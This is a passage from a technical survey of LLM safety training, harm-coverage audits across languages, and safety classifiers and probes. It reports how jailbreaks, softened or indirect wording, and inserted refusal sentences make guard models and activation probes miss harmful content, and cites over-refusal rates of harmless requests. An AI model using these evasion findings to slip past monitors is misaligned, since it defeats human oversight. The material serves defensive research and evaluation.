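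After retraining, Qwen2.5 used more tokens per turn on harmless tasks (182, up from 124), while Qwen3 used fewer (262, down from 1,172) because the length penalty cut its long reasoning. Training required a machine with four A100 processors and a judge model to compare the attempts.

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to make a similar decision in ordinary chat. Before each reply, the model assesses the user's intent and writes "comply" or "refuse". The researchers know which training conversations are harmful, so a simple rule can check the decision without a judge model. The rule also requires a reply, because otherwise the model could get a full score by writing "refuse" and nothing else.

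Llama 3.1 8B's average rate of safe answers rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. Its refusal rate on harmless questions also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% on XSTest and from 30.0% to 54.4% on a harder test of over-refusal. These increases in over-refusal are much larger than those HARC reported for the same model, although the training data and attacks were different.

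The written decision works much like the `status` field in a schema, which also comes before the rest of the answer. Ma and colleagues tested only chat, but their method could be extended to reward a model for choosing the right `status`, which a rule could check just as easily.

### Correcting reasoning that overrides a warning

Some reasoning models flag a request as risky in their reasoning, then justify answering it anyway. Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to avoid this with a method called Chain-of-Guardrail. They ran 15,000 harmful requests from public datasets through each model and used a classifier to find reasoning that followed this pattern.

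They then corrected the reasoning in one of two ways. Safety Recomposition keeps the part where the model notices the risk but rewrites its analysis and its plan for the answer. Safety Backtrack leaves the faulty reasoning in place and adds a self-check that catches the mistake. When training on the second kind, the loss covers only the self-check and the final answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

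where $\mathcal{T}$ contains the positions of those tokens. The model reads the faulty reasoning but doesn't learn to produce it. Recovery examples work the same way, with a harmful answer in place of faulty reasoning.

| Qwen3 32B | ASR on WildJailbreak | Average harmful rate, five safety tests | Average score, four reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.2 | 39.8 | 85.8 |
| Safety Backtrack | 8.8 | 9.9 | 83.6 |
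| Safety Recomposition | 3.2 | 6.1 | 84.9 |
| SafeKey, an earlier method | 7.3 | 9.6 | 75.0 |

SafeKey was nearly as safe, but its reasoning score fell by more than ten points. Correcting only the step that goes wrong seems to do less damage than changing how the model reasons overall. On the smaller Qwen3 8B, the two new methods were about equally safe, so Safety Recomposition may not lead on every model.

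All the training requests were harmful, and the same set-up caused over-refusal in Chen and colleagues' first run. The reasoning tests wouldn't reveal over-refusal, because their mathematics, science and programming questions don't resemble harmful requests. A developer using this method should add harmless requests that raise similar concerns, so that training also covers cases where the concern proves unfounded.

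### Safe-completion training and structured output

The methods described so far teach a model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. OpenAI's safe-completion training, published in August 2025, addresses a different problem. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had learned to judge requests by the user's apparent intent, which a change of wording can hide. It fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a blunter request for the same information.

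As OpenAI describes in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, fine-tuning first shows the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, graders then score each final response for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both between 0 and 1, and multiply the scores:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a complete but dangerous answer has $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, a bare refusal has $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and a careful partial answer has $h = 0.6$ and $s = 0.9$. The rewards in this invented example are 0, 0.1 and 0.54, so the model learns to give the partial answer.

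OpenAI tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly malicious ones, apart from a small decline for illicit activity. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mainly because the model offered safe alternatives.

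The second pair was o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. GPT-5's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of them moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. People who compared answers without seeing OpenAI's policy also found GPT-5 safer and more helpful.

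The paper's main experiments don't test schemas, multiple-choice questions or tool calls. GPT-5 resisted the multiple-choice questions that people wrote for Chen and colleagues far better than those it wrote itself. Neither result isolates the effect of safe-completion training, because GPT-5 differs from the other models in many other ways.

The method may work less well on structured output, because a partial answer needs free text and a field with four permitted values has no room for one. Tool use is also a problem. The graders in the published method are given only the prompt and the final response, so a model that made a harmful tool call and then wrote a careful message could earn a high reward. Extending the method to tools would require grading the calls as well.

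### Choosing a method by diagnosis

The right training data depends on where the model fails, which the plain request, the changed format and the probe help to establish.

| Diagnosis | Training to try first | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Unused safeguard on a form | Refusals in that form, with matched harmless examples | The pilot covered one model and one format |
| Unused safeguard in tool calls | Comparisons of whole runs, as in MOSAIC | The model may refuse more harmless tasks |
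| Harm noticed in the reasoning, then overridden | Corrected reasoning, as in Chain-of-Guardrail | The developer should add harmless requests |
| Refusal collapses after a harmful opening | Recovery examples from many points in the answer | The format must let the model change course |
| Lost recognition | Examples that connect the new wording or format with the harm | HARC has little signal to strengthen |
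| Missing safeguard | A policy and new examples for that kind of harm | The methods above need to know what counts as harmful |

HARC also fits the first row when training on examples alone causes too much over-refusal and the developer can train on activations. Safe-completion training is more useful for dual-use requests, where a yes-or-no decision is too crude.

When the model fills in a form, the refusals in its training data should use exactly the structure the software accepts. If the deployed schema has a "declined" status, the model should learn to write that status and a permitted reason. Refusals that begin with "Sorry" would teach it an opening that constrained decoding blocks.

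In the last row, the developer has to define the harm and collect examples before any of this training can begin.

### Whether training in one format carries over to another

Developers can't write examples for every form and tool, so it matters whether refusals learned in one format appear in others. They can measure this by dividing the drop in attack success rate in an untrained format by the drop in the trained one. A value of 1 means the untrained format improved as much as the trained one, 0 means it didn't improve, and a negative value means it got worse.

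Training a model to recover from harmful text at the opening of an answer also helped it recover later in the answer. With 50-token harmful passages, the attack success rate (ASR) was 71.4 points lower at the opening than after training on plain refusals, and 58.1 points lower at random later points, so 81% of the reduction carried over. But both tests used ordinary prose and differed only in position.

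Chua and colleagues' results come closer to testing a change of format, since code completion alters the form of both the request and the answer. Ordinary refusal training on prose cut Llama's ASR on the three prose attacks by an average of 39.9 points but raised its ASR on code completion by 10.5 points. The ratio of the code-completion reduction to the prose reduction was therefore −0.26 for Llama, and it was −0.17 for Qwen. With HARC, the ratios were positive but small, at 0.14 for Llama and 0.12 for Qwen.

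Each figure comes from a single training run, so the apparent worsening on code completion could partly be chance. The attack also disguises the request, so the model may have failed to recognise the harm regardless of output format. Even so, a developer who tested only prose after ordinary refusal training would have seen a large improvement and missed that code completion had not improved.

MOSAIC's gains carried over between tool environments. After the training, Qwen2.5 leaked private information in 26% of runs on a privacy benchmark it hadn't trained on, down from 32%. All the tests involved tools, so they don't show whether the training would help on a multiple-choice form. Gains from chat training may also carry over only partly to tool use, given the earlier finding that models represent harm with partly different neurons in the two settings.

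Chen and colleagues could have obtained more direct evidence from their pilot by also testing the trained model on their other formats. A developer can do this with little extra effort by training on two or three formats, with harmful and harmless examples in each, and testing on another format left out of training. If the attack success rate stays high in that format, the model has learned to refuse only in particular formats, and every new one will need its own training examples or a safeguard outside the model.

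## Finding and covering kinds of harm that had no safety training

Developers can't write training examples for a harm nobody has noticed. They first have to find the harms that safety training left out, then decide how the model should respond to them.

### How gaps arise

Developers usually organise safety work around a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm that the model should handle. If the list omits a harm, probably nobody will write examples for it. A listed category can also be so broad that the examples miss some of the harms in it. For instance, a developer could collect a thousand examples of fraud, all about fake investments and stolen cards, without including a swindle found only in one small trade.

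One organisation's safety tests can fall entirely outside another's categories of harm. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed Swahili tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information to an international exercise on models that use tools. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, couldn't place those tests in any of their six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. Someone who hears that a national institute tested AI safety in Swahili might wrongly assume that it tested for hate speech.

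A developer may also have examples of a harm in English but none in another language. Or they may expect a model that refuses familiar harms to refuse a new one too, even though it responds to the new harm differently.

### Comparing the policy, the training data and the model's answers

A developer can find gaps by listing kinds of harm and recording, for each one, the rule in the written policy, the number of training examples in each language, and how often the model responds safely to plain requests. The list needs more than one source, because a list built only from the company's own taxonomy would have the same omissions. The developer can look for additions in other developers' taxonomies and in user complaints, and can ask people who work in the relevant trades.

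| Kind of harm (invented figures) | Written rule | Training examples | Plain requests refused or answered within limits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tracking | Refuse | 1,200 | 94% | Covered |
| Small-trade swindle | None | 0 | 4% | Omission |
| Graphic violence in fiction | Allow | 0 | 2% | Deliberate permission |
| Self-harm, in Hausa | Give support, no instructions | 900 in English, 0 in Hausa | 55% | Language gap |
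| Forged invoices | Refuse | 800 | 35% | Training didn't work well |

The swindle and the violent fiction have almost the same rates, and neither has training examples. Only the written rule shows that the developer chose to allow the fiction and overlooked the swindle. The developer already has a rule and plenty of examples for forged invoices, so the next step is to check whether those examples resemble the requests that the model answers.

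Matching a policy to a dataset takes care because similar labels can mean different things. Onuoha and colleagues counted a dataset towards a category only if its definition fitted theirs. One Hausa dataset uses a single label, "offensive", for both hate speech and harassment, so they counted it under both and noted the overlap. They also kept the original labels so that others could check their decisions.

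The number of test prompts in each category matters too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts, with at least ten in each of 14 categories. Overall, the models complied fully with 17% of the prompts and partially with 4%. Ten prompts can reveal a category that a model never refuses, but they are too few to measure a refusal rate well. If a model refuses five of the ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate runs from 24% to 76%.

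Li and colleagues also recorded the reasons models gave for declining. Some refusals cited the model's rules or the harm, while others claimed that the model lacked the ability or the tools. A coverage audit should count the second group separately, because a model that declines for lack of a tool might comply once it has one.

An average score can hide a category of harm that safety training missed. HarmBench, the public test set used earlier to check probes, has seven categories of very different sizes. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) counts 398 usable items, of which 100 are on copyright and only 25 on harassment. A model that failed every harassment item and passed all the others would score 93.7%.

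### The categories that models refuse least

Models seem to be weakest on fraud and other non-violent crime. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) divides one set of harmful requests into eight groups and reports the share that received an answer. The share was highest for fraud and non-violent crime, at 69% of 121 requests, and lowest for sexual content, at 37%. It was 52% for violence and weapons, and 42% for illegal goods and drugs. Computer crime was at 57%, but that group had only 37 requests, so the interval is wide, from about 41% to 72%.

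These shares don't show whether a developer deliberately permitted an answer or left that kind of harm out of safety training. OpenAI's tests of its open model gpt-oss-120b are more useful here because the graders applied OpenAI's own policy and counted any answer it permits as safe. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for an older set of fairly straightforward requests and a newer set of longer conversations that resemble real use. The table shows the percentage of answers not graded unsafe.

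| Category | Older, simpler set | Newer, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 100.0 | 69.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 100.0 | 96.7 |

Non-violent wrongdoing had the lowest score of the 11 categories in the newer set. In that category, 30.8% of answers failed OpenAI's own standard, so a permissive policy can't explain the failures.

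They don't prove that a safeguard was missing either. The model scored perfectly on the same category in the simpler set, so it had learned to handle at least some non-violent wrongdoing. It may fail to apply that training in long conversations, or the newer set may include kinds of wrongdoing that the simpler one left out. A developer can find out which by rewriting each failed conversation as a single plain request.

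The two tests used different requests and measures, but non-violent crime ranked last in both. Fraud also stood out when *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* expressed harmful requests as tool operations. But the pattern may not hold in every language. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, found high rates of unsafe answers on gender, health and political misinformation.

### Safety data in French, Swahili and Hausa

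Onuoha and colleagues' August 2026 audit covered 20 safety datasets. Many contain several languages, so the researchers assessed each language's part separately, which gave them 25 parts: eight in French, ten in Swahili and seven in Hausa. They also recorded where the text came from. Native text was originally written by people in that language. Transcreated text is a translation that native speakers have adapted to the local culture.

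| Harm | French | Swahili | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native and translated | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native and translated | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | Native and translated | Transcreated only | None |
| Extremism | Translated only | Native, but only incitement | None |
| Sexual content | Native and translated | Transcreated only | Translated only |
| Misinformation | Translated only | Native | Synthetic or translated only |

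French and Swahili each have native data for four of the six categories, and Hausa has it for two. The amount of text available in a language doesn't fully explain these differences, since Swahili has native data on misinformation and French doesn't. The Swahili misinformation data came from local researchers studying false claims around an election.

Onuoha and colleagues are most concerned about self-harm and sexual content. Neither African language has native data on these topics. People often discuss both through hints and euphemisms that a translation from English won't contain, so a developer who translates English examples into Hausa may teach the model to recognise sentences that few Hausa speakers would write.

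Even the entries marked "native" are of little use for refusal training. Most of the native Hausa and Swahili datasets consist of social media posts with labels such as "hate" or "abusive". A developer could train a classifier on them, but refusal training requires requests paired with suitable answers.

Published dataset sizes can also overstate how much data is available. One Hausa dataset's repository lists 17,150 posts, but the folder that should hold them doesn't exist. One paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release contains only 300. One Swahili collection of 101,014 items merges three older collections, and other datasets in the audit reuse some of the same posts, so adding up the published totals would count those posts more than once.

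One project used the same process to translate safety policies and sample conversations into Hausa and Swahili, with 70 as the lowest acceptable score. The Swahili policies scored 93.30. The Hausa policies scored only 66.37, but the project released them anyway. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the process failed only on the policies, which were more complex. A developer who translates a safety policy should therefore check the policy itself, not only the sample conversations.

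Only one person rated each part of the audit, and the researchers found datasets by following citations, so they expect to have missed some. The audit covered only published data, which may differ greatly from what a commercial developer trains on. A model can also carry over what it learned in English. It may therefore have a safeguard in a language whose row in the table is empty, but the empty row is still a reason to test the model in that language.

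Some test results suggest a gap. In a test from one of the audited datasets, refusal rates were near 90% in English and around 40% in Hausa, but the test had only 14 requests per language and no native speaker had reviewed the Hausa.

A 2023-era model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of Swahili jailbreak prompts, but a 2026 study found that single prompts of this kind mostly no longer worked on commercial models. Multi-turn jailbreaks still produced harmful answers about 42–71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Onuoha and colleagues' audit found native single-turn data in both African languages but no native multi-turn data, which they see as a likely reason for the difference.

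But they also report that the multi-turn attacks succeed about as often in English, which has much more safety data. If so, a shortage of Swahili or Hausa data can't be the main reason these attacks work. The native single-turn data is mostly labelled posts, so it probably did little to stop the older jailbreaks. The researchers say their evidence doesn't establish a cause.

The developer needs matched harmless requests in each language as well as each format. IndicSafe found that Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, so a high refusal rate on harmful Punjabi prompts would be weak evidence of coverage.

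### Refusal and moral judgement

A model may recognize that a new kind of conduct is wrong and still help with it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) argues that refusal in some models responds to a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgement uses much more information.

The main experiment, from September 2026, used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer publishes versions from different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson first used three collections of moral texts to find directions in the model's activations that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. These directions contain much of the model's representation of right and wrong.

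The experiment then used 42 pairs of closely matched requests, where the model should approve of one and disapprove of the other. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request into the model's run on the other and measured how far this moved two signals just before the answer, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. Copying only the first $k$ moral directions shows how much each signal depends on them:

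$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change in the signal when copying } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{change in the signal when copying everything}}$$

| Moral directions copied | $R$ for moral judgement | $R$ for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

As more moral directions were copied, the effect on judgement kept growing, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Copying only one direction for harm gave an $R$ of 0.33 for refusal, which is higher than copying all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on harm in a narrow sense and do not depend on most of the moral information the model has learned.

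The evidence for that contrast is only suggestive. The difference between the two signals was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so it could be zero. The harm direction also accounts for only a third of the change in refusal. And OLMo refused only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent, so there was little refusal to study.

In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, copying the moral directions had about the same effect on refusal (0.85) as on judgement (0.79), so its refusals seem to draw on broad moral information. Qwen2.5 7B fell in between, and 19 pairs were too few to tell which pattern it follows. In GPT-OSS-20B, the refusal direction was more similar to the harm direction than to the other moral directions, but this is only a correlation.

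In a model like OLMo, the developer can't rely on general moral knowledge to cover a new harm. A new kind of swindle, for example, might not trigger the narrow signal the model learned to refuse on, even if the model classifies it as dishonest when prompted. The study didn't compare harms that were in the safety training with harms that weren't, so its results don't show how often this happens.

A developer could use the same mismatch to search for gaps by collecting requests from many trades, asking the model whether each one is wrong, and separately asking it for help. Requests that the model labels wrong but still helps with would be good candidates for a new rule. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would miss any harm that the model doesn't label wrong.

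### From a new rule to a trained model

The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes most of the steps needed to cover a list of harms. Solar Open is an open Korean and English model with 102 billion parameters, made by the South Korean company Upstage.

The first step is to write the rule. Upstage set out 38 risk categories and a way to respond to each, but it names them only in broad groups, including surveillance, fraud, political manipulation, emotional manipulation and unregulated professional advice. A developer covering the small-trade swindle needs a more specific rule than "refuse fraud", such as this invented one: "Don't help a seller carry out this swindle or hide it from buyers. Do explain how buyers can recognise it, how inspectors test for it and where to report it." The second sentence is as important as the first because the people writing examples need to know what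 the model should still answer.

Next, the developer decides whether the model should refuse or give a limited answer. Upstage has its model refuse clearly harmful requests, such as those about bomb-making and hacking, while explaining the risks and suggesting something safer. For self-harm, it trains the model to offer support and crisis contacts without giving any method, because a bare refusal could leave someone without help. It also uses limited answers for political controversies and professional advice. These answers resemble OpenAI's safe completions, but Upstage chooses the type of response by the category of request.

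The developer then collects harmful requests and near misses, which are harmless requests that look harmful. Upstage took near misses from the public collection WildGuardMix, including medical research questions and educational discussions of historical atrocities, and wrote answers that followed its own policy. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) sorts near misses by what makes them look harmful. After filtering, its collection had 3,302 near misses based on words with two meanings, 2,537 based on figurative language and 762 based on technical policy terms.

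For the swindle, near misses could include a buyer who suspects a seller, an inspector who asks how to detect the trick, and an honest seller who uses the same trade terms. The set should also include the output formats and languages people will use with the model. Native speakers should write some of the requests, since translated ones may lack the words people use.

Upstage first fine-tuned the model on examples of both kinds of response and on the near misses. After the reinforcement learning that improved the model's reasoning, Upstage trained it on the policy again using direct preference optimisation, with scenarios from the same 38 categories and separate rewards for appropriate refusals and limited answers.

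The final step is to test the model. Upstage's published results cover knowledge, mathematics, programming and similar skills but include no safety benchmark, so they don't show how well the model handles the 38 categories Upstage planned for. An auditor should ask for the results in each category and language, because a long list of categories alone is weak evidence of coverage.

To test the new rule, the developer should set aside whole variations of the harm, not just random requests. If every version of the swindle appears in training, the test can't show whether the model will recognise a new one. *Safety for Whom?* uses three separate test sets for a politics category, with 6,000, 1,540 and 1,539 prompts, as well as general tests of harmful requests.

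Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones need a separate test. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

### Applying a new policy with gpt-oss-safeguard

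Before retraining a model, a developer can apply a new rule by giving it to a classifier that reads written policies. OpenAI released two open models for this in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The developer supplies a policy and a piece of text, and the classifier reasons about whether the text breaks the policy and returns a label. To cover the swindle, the developer adds a rule against it to the policy. This adds a filter but doesn't repair the model's refusal training.

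OpenAI reports three tests. In the first, the classifier received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the text correctly under every one. The other two used F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged texts that really break the policy) and recall $R$ (the share of texts breaking the policy that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives the results in per cent.

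| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The 46.3% counts a text as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every policy, so accuracy under each policy may be much higher. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and errors under each were independent, accuracy of about 86% per policy would produce this score, since $0.86^5$ is about 0.47. A developer who puts many rules into one prompt should still expect at least one wrong label on a large share of texts. Checking a new rule separately may work better, although OpenAI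 doesn't report that comparison.

The extra training raised the 120b model's score on the multiple-policy test from 32.5% to 46.3%, but added only about two to three points on the other two tests. The 20b model did nearly as well as the 120b model on all three tests, so a developer can reasonably start with the smaller one.

OpenAI reported all of these figures itself, and none comes from a test on a newly discovered harm. Before relying on the classifier, the developer should test it on labelled examples of the new harm. The developer can reuse the test requests and near misses collected for retraining.

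OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than one that reasons from a policy. Reasoning also takes time and computing power. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what the reasoning model checks, and sometimes lets the reasoning model finish after the user has received an answer.

The classifier may also be weaker in some languages. OpenAI tested the two models on translated general-knowledge questions. At the highest reasoning level, the larger one scored 84.4% in French, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. The test measured knowledge in chat rather than classification, and it didn't include Hausa. A developer who wants to use the classifier to fill a gap in Hausa would first need Hausa speakers to label a test set.

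## What separate safety classifiers miss and where to place them

A separate classifier can cover a new kind of harm while the developer is still collecting training examples. It also helps when a strict schema leaves the model no way to write a refusal, because the software can act on the classifier's output instead. But a classifier can only assess what it is given, and it often misses the same requests that the model fails to refuse.

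### Five places for a classifier

| Position | What the classifier can see | What it can miss | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The prompt, with any options or schema | Harm that appears only in the answer | One check, which can run while the model starts writing |
| Finished answer | The prompt and the whole answer | Tool calls that have already run | The user waits for the full answer and the check |
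| During generation | The prompt and the answer so far | Harm that becomes clear only later | Repeated short checks |
| Each tool call | The proposed call and earlier steps | Harm that depends on later steps | A pause before every call |
| Activations | The model's internal state | Harm that the model itself doesn't register | Very little, because the model has already computed them |

The output format affects how much context the classifier needs. The answer to a forced-choice question may be the single letter B, which the classifier can't judge without seeing the question and the options. A classifier for tool calls similarly needs to know what the user asked for and who may receive the data.

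A check on only the final answer also misses harmful content in the model's reasoning. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, gives an example in which the reasoning contained an explanation of how to hide a prohibited item, but the model refused in its final answer. Applications that show or store the reasoning need to check it too.

Checking during generation can catch harm that wasn't apparent in the request, because Chua and colleagues found that a model's harm signal sometimes returns once it starts writing. But the user may already have read part of the answer by the time the software stops it.

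*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) uses three measures that suit a guard in any of these positions. The latency ratio is the average time per task with the guard divided by the time without it. The false positive rate is the share of safe instructions that the guard blocks, and the bypass rate is the share of unsafe tasks in which it never intervenes.

False alarms and delays add up when a classifier checks every step. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool calls and takes half a second to check each one. In a harmless task with 20 calls, it adds ten seconds. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. *ToolSafe* (2026), which presents a guard for individual tool calls, argues that guards with several stages of reasoning are too slow to check every call.

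### Refusal wording that makes a harmful answer look safe

A classifier that reads the answer can mistake a refusal sentence for proof that the whole answer is safe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces this error to how developers build training data. They often take safe answers from models that refuse harmful prompts, and unsafe answers from models without safety training. The WildGuardMix dataset contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "harmless". In another dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A classifier can fit such data well by treating refusal wording as safe.

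To test this, the researchers inserted a refusal sentence into harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences and counted a failure if any of them changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they also tried three sentences that weren't refusals. The table gives results for sentences inserted at the start of the answer, as percentages of about 280 harmful answers.

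| Guard | Caught in original form | Verdict changed by a refusal | Verdict changed by a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard changed its verdict on more than half of the harmful answers it had flagged. The two Nemotron guards were barely affected. Both were trained on Aegis2, a dataset whose developers added 5,200 safe answers that explain a danger, offer another kind of help or redirect the conversation, as well as direct refusals. More varied safe answers probably help, but the Nemotron guards also differ from the others in ways besides their training data.

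Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data isn't public, also had the problem. It also occurred when the refusal came at the end of the answer instead of the beginning. On a second test set, the smallest Llama Guard 3 changed its verdict on 39.1% of harmful answers when a refusal was placed at the end.

These inserted sentences are artificial, but models produce similar mixtures on their own. Some refuse and then help anyway, and reasoning models often add a disclaimer to a harmful answer instead of refusing. A model trained to recover from a harmful opening can produce harmful text followed by a refusal. After that kind of training, a developer should check that the classifier still flags the harmful part.

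Feng and colleagues also reduced the error without retraining, by finding and suppressing a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons linked to it. Across seven guards, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. This repair requires access to the guard's weights.

### Requests that both the model and the monitor miss

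A monitor prevents no harm by flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* therefore measured how often monitors flag the requests that a model answers. The researchers wrote each of 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect wording without changing its aim. They sent each version to Gemma 4 31B eight times and counted it as answered if the model helped at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

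Each monitor was set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of indirectly worded requests that each monitor flagged.

| Monitor | What it reads | Flagged when the model refused | Flagged when the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text of the request | 26 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Text of the request | 55 | 26 |
| WildGuard | Text of the request | 63 | 47 |
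| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Text of the request | 63 | 55 |
| Linear probe | Activations at the last token | 67 | 21 |
| Attention probe | Activations at all tokens | 71 | 22 |
| Latent Guard | Activations at the end of the request | 66 | 24 |

A high overall score can hide how much a classifier misses. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.91 on the indirect requests but missed 79% of those that the model answered.

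The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer wording. Answering would be right if the softer wording had made the requests milder, so the answers were graded against the original requests. Two graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 297 of the 344. The best monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, still let 153 of the 344 through, and Llama Guard 3 let 321 through.

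The model and the guards both seem to rely on blunt wording to recognise harm. As the wording became softer, the harm signal fell inside both Gemma and Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the requests that the model had answered. Shifting the guard's activations from the pattern typical of indirect wording towards the one typical of blunt wording, without changing the text, raised that rate to 100%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. A shift calculated from harmless prompts alone raised it to 96%, so the guard was responding largely to bluntness.

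Soft wording causes at least a partial loss of recognition in both the model and the guard. A harmful question on a form, however, may be worded plainly. A classifier on the request should therefore help more with an unused safeguard than with lost recognition. The study varied only the wording, so a developer would have to confirm this on the form in use.

Retraining helped, but the classifier needed harmless examples as well as harmful ones. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests in all three wordings, it flagged 98% of the held-out indirect requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%, but it also flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training data cut those false alarms to 1.1% and lowered detection to 89%. False alarms on XSTest's harmless questions still rose from 0.4% to 9.4%.

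Training on near misses helps prevent over-refusal in a model, but it made one version of the guard much worse. That version was trained on harmful requests in their original wording, and it caught 42% of the indirect requests that the model answered. Adding 1,350 near misses from a public collection to the training data cut the share it caught to 4%. Many near misses are worded indirectly and all are labeled "safe", so the guard learned to ignore indirect wording. Developers should pair near misses with harmful requests written in the same style.

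The main results also held when Qwen3 32B was the protected model, but all the requests were in English and none involved a longer conversation.

### Probes that read only the last token

Many probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed everything before it. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested how well this works when a jailbreak template surrounds the harmful request, using probes trained on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts they flagged.

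| Model | Plain harmful requests | Same requests inside a jailbreak | Harmless XSTest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 23.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 36.0 |

Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks, but the probes already flagged 23% to 36% of the harmless questions. Making the probe sixteen times as wide barely improved detection in Llama and Mistral, and worsened it in OLMo.

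The evidence of harm often appeared before the last token of the prompt. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and in all of them the probe's score was high at the request's tokens but had fallen below the threshold by the last token.

That result is weaker than it sounds because, when Doda used the highest score from any token, the probe flagged every harmless XSTest question as well as every jailbreak. A probe that gives a high score somewhere in every prompt will often give one inside a harmful request too, so a single high score is little evidence of harm.

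Doda then looked at how the activations change over the course of the user's text. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as a series of moves between a few unseen states. Doda fitted one to harmful prompts and another to harmless ones, and scored each new sequence $z_1, \dots, z_T$ by which of the two explains it better:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_1,\dots,z_T) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_1,\dots,z_T)\right]$$

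This score caught 652 of the 696 jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed. It flagged between 6% and 15% of the XSTest questions, fewer than the original probes did. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished defence. Nobody has yet tested the method against attackers who adapt to it, or on prompts of matched length, which matters because jailbreak templates make prompts longer.

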